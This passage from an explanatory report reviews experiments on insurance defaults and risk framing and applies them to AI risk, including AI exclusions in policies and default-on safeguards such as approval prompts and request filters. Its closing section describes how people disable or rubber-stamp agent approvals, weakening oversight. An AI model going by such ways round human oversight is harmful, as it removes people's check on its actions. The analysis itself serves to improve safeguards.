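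These were real purchases, but prices and attitudes to lawsuits may have differed between the states, though they would have to differ greatly to explain a gap of 55 percentage points. The effect of New Jersey's default also seems to have lasted, since Claims Journal (2005) reports that about 92% of the state's drivers had the limited right by then. Kunreuther and Pauly point out that nobody knows which default left drivers better off.

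In *Default options and insurance demand*, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021) asked 1,187 homeowners in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to imagine a new home with a 1 in 1,250 chance of flooding each year, a slightly rarer risk than the one in the worked example. Flood cover cost €64 a year, equal to the expected annual loss if a flood caused €80,000 of damage. About half could add flood cover to a policy against fire and burglary. The others had a policy that already included it, and could remove it to save the €64.

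Including flood cover by default raised take-up by 17 to 18 percentage points in the Netherlands, but made no overall difference in the United Kingdom. About 83% of the British homeowners chose the cover anyway, which left less room for a default to raise take-up. The default did affect British homeowners who were very averse to risk, and those who reported no experience of floods or flood insurance. A little over a third of the Dutch effect came from how people thought about the choice. People who had to remove the cover worried more about regretting it after a flood, and were less likely to find the cover expensive, than people who had to add it.

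All of these choices were hypothetical. The best evidence from real purchases comes from an American insurer that sold an unusual addition to its flood policies. For $35 a year, the addition would pay up to $10,000 toward rebuilding a flooded house with water-resistant materials. Conell-Price, Kousky and Kunreuther (2022) estimate in *Encouraging resiliency through autoenrollment in supplemental flood insurance coverage* that take-up rose from 12% to 32% when the insurer included the addition by default. The insurer chose who got the default by region and date, not at random, but the researchers used earlier sales in both regions to adjust for differences between them. Even when the addition was included by default, about two thirds of customers removed it.

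Kunreuther and Pauly found a smaller effect in an experiment on health insurance. Their 811 participants chose between two plans, one of which covered less of the cost of an illness. Making the more generous plan the default raised the share who chose it by 10 to 14 percentage points. Changing its price from a bargain to a bad deal lowered that share by only 1 to 5 points. When the researchers switched the default in a second round, 58% of participants stuck with the same plan, 23% took the default both times and 19% rejected it both times.

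| Choice | Effect of the default | Real purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue, New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 55 percentage points | Yes, but the states may differ in other ways |
| Flood-resistant rebuilding, United States | 20 percentage points | Yes |
| Flood cover, Netherlands | 17 to 18 percentage points | No |
| Flood cover, United Kingdom | No overall effect | No |
| More generous health plan | 10 to 14 percentage points | No, but about 1 in 100 participants played for real money |

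Improving an insurance product can raise take-up more than changing the default. Kunreuther, Conell-Price and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of a Government Risk Pool and an Opt-Out Framing*, offered Canadian homeowners earthquake cover in an online experiment. Homeowners who had to refuse the cover were more than 1.6 times as likely to take it as those who had to ask for it. Replacing the existing private policy with a proposed public-private scheme made homeowners about 2.5 times as likely to take cover.

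### Describing a yearly risk over 30 years

A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. For a constant yearly chance *p*, the chance of at least one flood in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The risk is the same, but 26% over 30 years is harder to dismiss as zero than 1% a year.

Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther tested the effect of a longer time frame in six online experiments with more than 9,000 people. In the first, participants had $95 and could give up 45 cents or take a 1% chance of losing $45. They made this choice 15 times and saw after each round whether the gamble had produced a loss. About 1 in 100 participants would play for real money. Some saw the 1% chance, while others saw only that 30 plays would bring a 26% chance of at least one loss. This second group was 12 percentage points more likely to give up the 45 cents in the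 first round.

The effect was 15 points when the researchers described the same choice as flood insurance, but only 6 points among residents of flood-prone counties. About 72% of those residents bought the insurance even when they saw the yearly figure, so fewer were left to persuade.

In nearly every case, the effect stayed about the same size through all 15 rounds, except that in the flood-prone counties it disappeared in the round just after a flood. Fifteen rounds of an online game take one sitting, so the experiments don't show that a homeowner or a board would still respond to the figure after 15 years.

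Another experiment varied the length of the time frame. The last column of the table applies the same periods to the worked example.

| Period | Chance of at least one flood, at 1% a year | Rise in take-up compared with showing the yearly chance | Chance of at least one disaster, at 1 in 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 14 percentage points | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 10% | 16 percentage points | 1% |
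| 30 years | 26% | 17 percentage points | 3% |
| 200 years | 87% | 17 percentage points | 18% |

Five years worked about as well as 30, so the size of the number was not the only thing that mattered. In the last experiment, people responded less to the same chance over 200 years than over ten, which suggests they noticed the time frame as well as the percentage.

Participants saw a 30-year risk beside a one-year price, which can lead to poor decisions because it makes insurance look like a better deal than it is. In one experiment, the premium was nearly three times the expected loss, and the longer time frame still raised take-up by about 13 percentage points. When participants in the flood-prone counties saw both the yearly and the 30-year chance, take-up was only 3 percentage points higher than with the yearly chance alone.

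A fair presentation to a board would put the cost and the benefit over the same period. In the worked example, the safeguard costs $20 million a year, or $600 million over 30 years, and prevents about $1.5 billion of expected harm in that time. The ratio of benefit to cost is the same as for one year, so a manager who has already done the yearly calculation learns nothing new. The longer period can help only a manager who dismissed the risk on seeing "1 in 1,000" and never did the calculation.

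### Thirty years of a changing technology

For a severe AI failure, the 30-year figure of 3% may still be too small to get much attention. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther warn that stretching a 0.1% yearly risk to ten years might not work, because the result is only 1%. In their last experiment, fewer than 40% of people bought insurance when shown a 1% chance over ten years, compared with more than 55% when shown a 10% chance. Some of that difference may have been good judgment, because the premium appears to have been the same for both groups, which would make the insurance a much worse deal against the smaller risk.

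They suggest presenting such a risk as an 18% chance over 200 years. That could make sense for river flooding, but nobody can say what AI will be like in 30 years, let alone 200.

The 3% figure also assumes that the yearly chance never changes. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles every year, the total reaches 3% in five years instead of 30. If safeguards improve and the chance halves every year, the total never exceeds 0.2%. A board that sees "3% over 30 years" is therefore seeing a forecast for constant risk, probably the least likely of these three cases.

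A shorter period would be easier to defend. A developer could estimate the chance of a disaster over the expected life of one model, or over a three-year budget plan, and revise the estimate with each release. But a shorter period would lose most of the psychological benefit, since a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is only 0.3% over three years.

Combining the risks of different failures would give a larger probability without forecasting many years ahead. If a company faces 20 separate kinds of severe failure, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year, it has about a 2% chance of at least one this year. A board that sees the 20 probabilities listed separately could ignore them all. However, the total is only as accurate as the estimates behind it, and it would be too high if several entries described the same failure in different words.

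### Policies that last several years

Many homeowners let their flood insurance lapse during years without a flood. *Long-Term Property Insurance* (Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2010) argues for longer contracts, which would keep homeowners covered through those years.

People seem to like longer insurance contracts. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015), in *Demand for fixed-price multi-year contracts*, ran an online game with real money at stake, in which players could insure a property against hurricanes for one period or two. When both contracts were priced at the expected loss, more than five times as many players favored the two-period contract as the one-period contract. Demand for the two-period contract stayed high when they raised its price to 5% or 10% above the expected loss and left the one-period price unchanged.

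*Demand for Multi-Year Catastrophe Insurance Contracts* (2021) also found that many people preferred long-term insurance, and that they tended to repeat their earlier decisions. Subsidies did not raise take-up. When changing the insured amount cost money, people were reluctant to update it, and some ended up with too little cover. A business whose use of AI triples during a three-year policy could become seriously underinsured unless the limit rises automatically.

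The experiments used a two-period game, which is much shorter than ten years of premiums, and a loading of 10%, which is far below the 50% in the worked example. They give clearer evidence that buyers value a stable price than of how much buyers would pay for it.

For AI, the main difficulty with multi-year policies falls on the insurer. An insurer that sells annual policies can raise the price or cancel at the end of the year. *Single-Year and Multi-year Insurance Policies in a Competitive Market* analyzes multi-year contracts in which the insurer can do neither. Suppose a three-year AI policy has a $100 million limit, and the annual chance of a full-limit loss starts at 1 in 1,000. If that chance doubles each year, the expected loss averages about $233,000 a year. If it halves each year, the average is about $58,000. A cautious insurer would charge for the first case, so a customer whose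 risk halved each year would pay four times its expected loss, before any loading.

One compromise would commit both sides for three years but tie the premium to an agreed measure, such as yearly safety test results. The buyer would lose the stable price that made long contracts popular in the experiments, but would still have cover after a year without a failure. The insurer could collect several years of data from the same buyer.

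Companies can make similar commitments to safeguards without an insurer. A developer could approve a safety budget for three years and require a board vote to cut it. The spending would then continue by default, and no one would have to argue for it every year as they do with an annual budget.

### When the customer is a company

These experiments tested homeowners and online participants, so they are only indirect evidence about companies. A large company may have a broker who explains what a policy excludes and a lawyer who reads the wording. Experience seems to weaken the effect of defaults. Robinson and colleagues cite a study in which environmental economists at a conference ignored a default for offsetting their carbon emissions.

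Being good with numbers may not make people less responsive to defaults, however. In the Dutch and British survey, people who solved a tricky arithmetic problem were as responsive to the default as people who got it wrong. A risk manager who has bought property insurance for 20 years may therefore resist a default on fire cover but still accept a policy's default terms on AI.

Silent cover for AI losses was an even stronger default than the ones in these experiments, because it had no separate price and businesses had no option to decline it. An exclusion reverses the default, so a business that does nothing loses the protection.

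Suppose an insurer adds an AI exclusion to 1,000 policies and offers to remove it for a fee. If customers behave like the American flood insurance buyers, about 120 will pay. If the insurer instead keeps the AI cover and offers a discount for giving it up, about 320 will keep it. The exact numbers would surely differ for AI, but hundreds of businesses could gain or lose cover depending on which option is the default. An insurer that wants to reduce its exposure has good reason to make exclusion the default, so this remedy works only if the insurer wants to sell AI cover.

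There seems to be no published count of how many businesses have noticed the new exclusions or bought the cover back. Evidence from flood insurance suggests that many may not notice. Only 39% of the British homeowners in the survey said they had flood insurance, although about 95% of all British homeowners have it. People who don't know that a policy protects them are unlikely to notice when an insurer removes the protection. Companies may be better informed, but a firm that assumes its policy covers AI, as many did in the survey by Jia and colleagues, could be right only until the next renewal.

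Putting AI cover back into a broader policy might also help by combining a rare risk with more likely ones. *Can we nudge insurance demand by bundling natural disaster risks* describes a 1977 experiment in which subjects were willing to spend more when a single policy covered both a rare, severe risk and a likely one. However, they paid in imaginary points, and experiments on bundling have had mixed results.

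### Safeguards that are on by default

AI developers also set defaults. Many coding agents ask for a person's approval before they run a command, unless the user turns this off. A company that sells access to a model can filter dangerous requests unless a customer has permission to change the filter. These defaults apply even to businesses that have never thought about severe failures, and the developer has to decide only once.

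Developers rarely publish how often customers turn such protections off, and the insurance experiments are a poor guide to how often they do. Unticking a $35 addition takes a moment and saves money once a year. An approval request interrupts someone's work many times a day, so people are much more tempted to switch it off. They may also leave it on but approve everything without reading it, which removes the protection even though the setting hasn't changed.

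The share of customers who keep a safeguard could also overstate how much protection it provides. Suppose 80 of 100 businesses leave approvals on, but the other 20 run 80% of the agents' actions. The safeguard covers only a fifth of what the agents do. This could easily happen, because heavy users have the most to gain from fewer interruptions and, like the experienced buyers in the insurance studies, may be the least influenced by a default. Developers could report the share of actions a safeguard covers, with separate figures for the actions that could do the most damage, such as moving money or deleting records.

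Defaults also do nothing to stop deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will turn off any protection that customers are allowed to turn off. For dangers like this, a developer has to lock the safeguard, even though this will annoy some legitimate users. A default suits smaller risks that fall mostly on the customer who turns it off, such as an agent deleting its owner's files.
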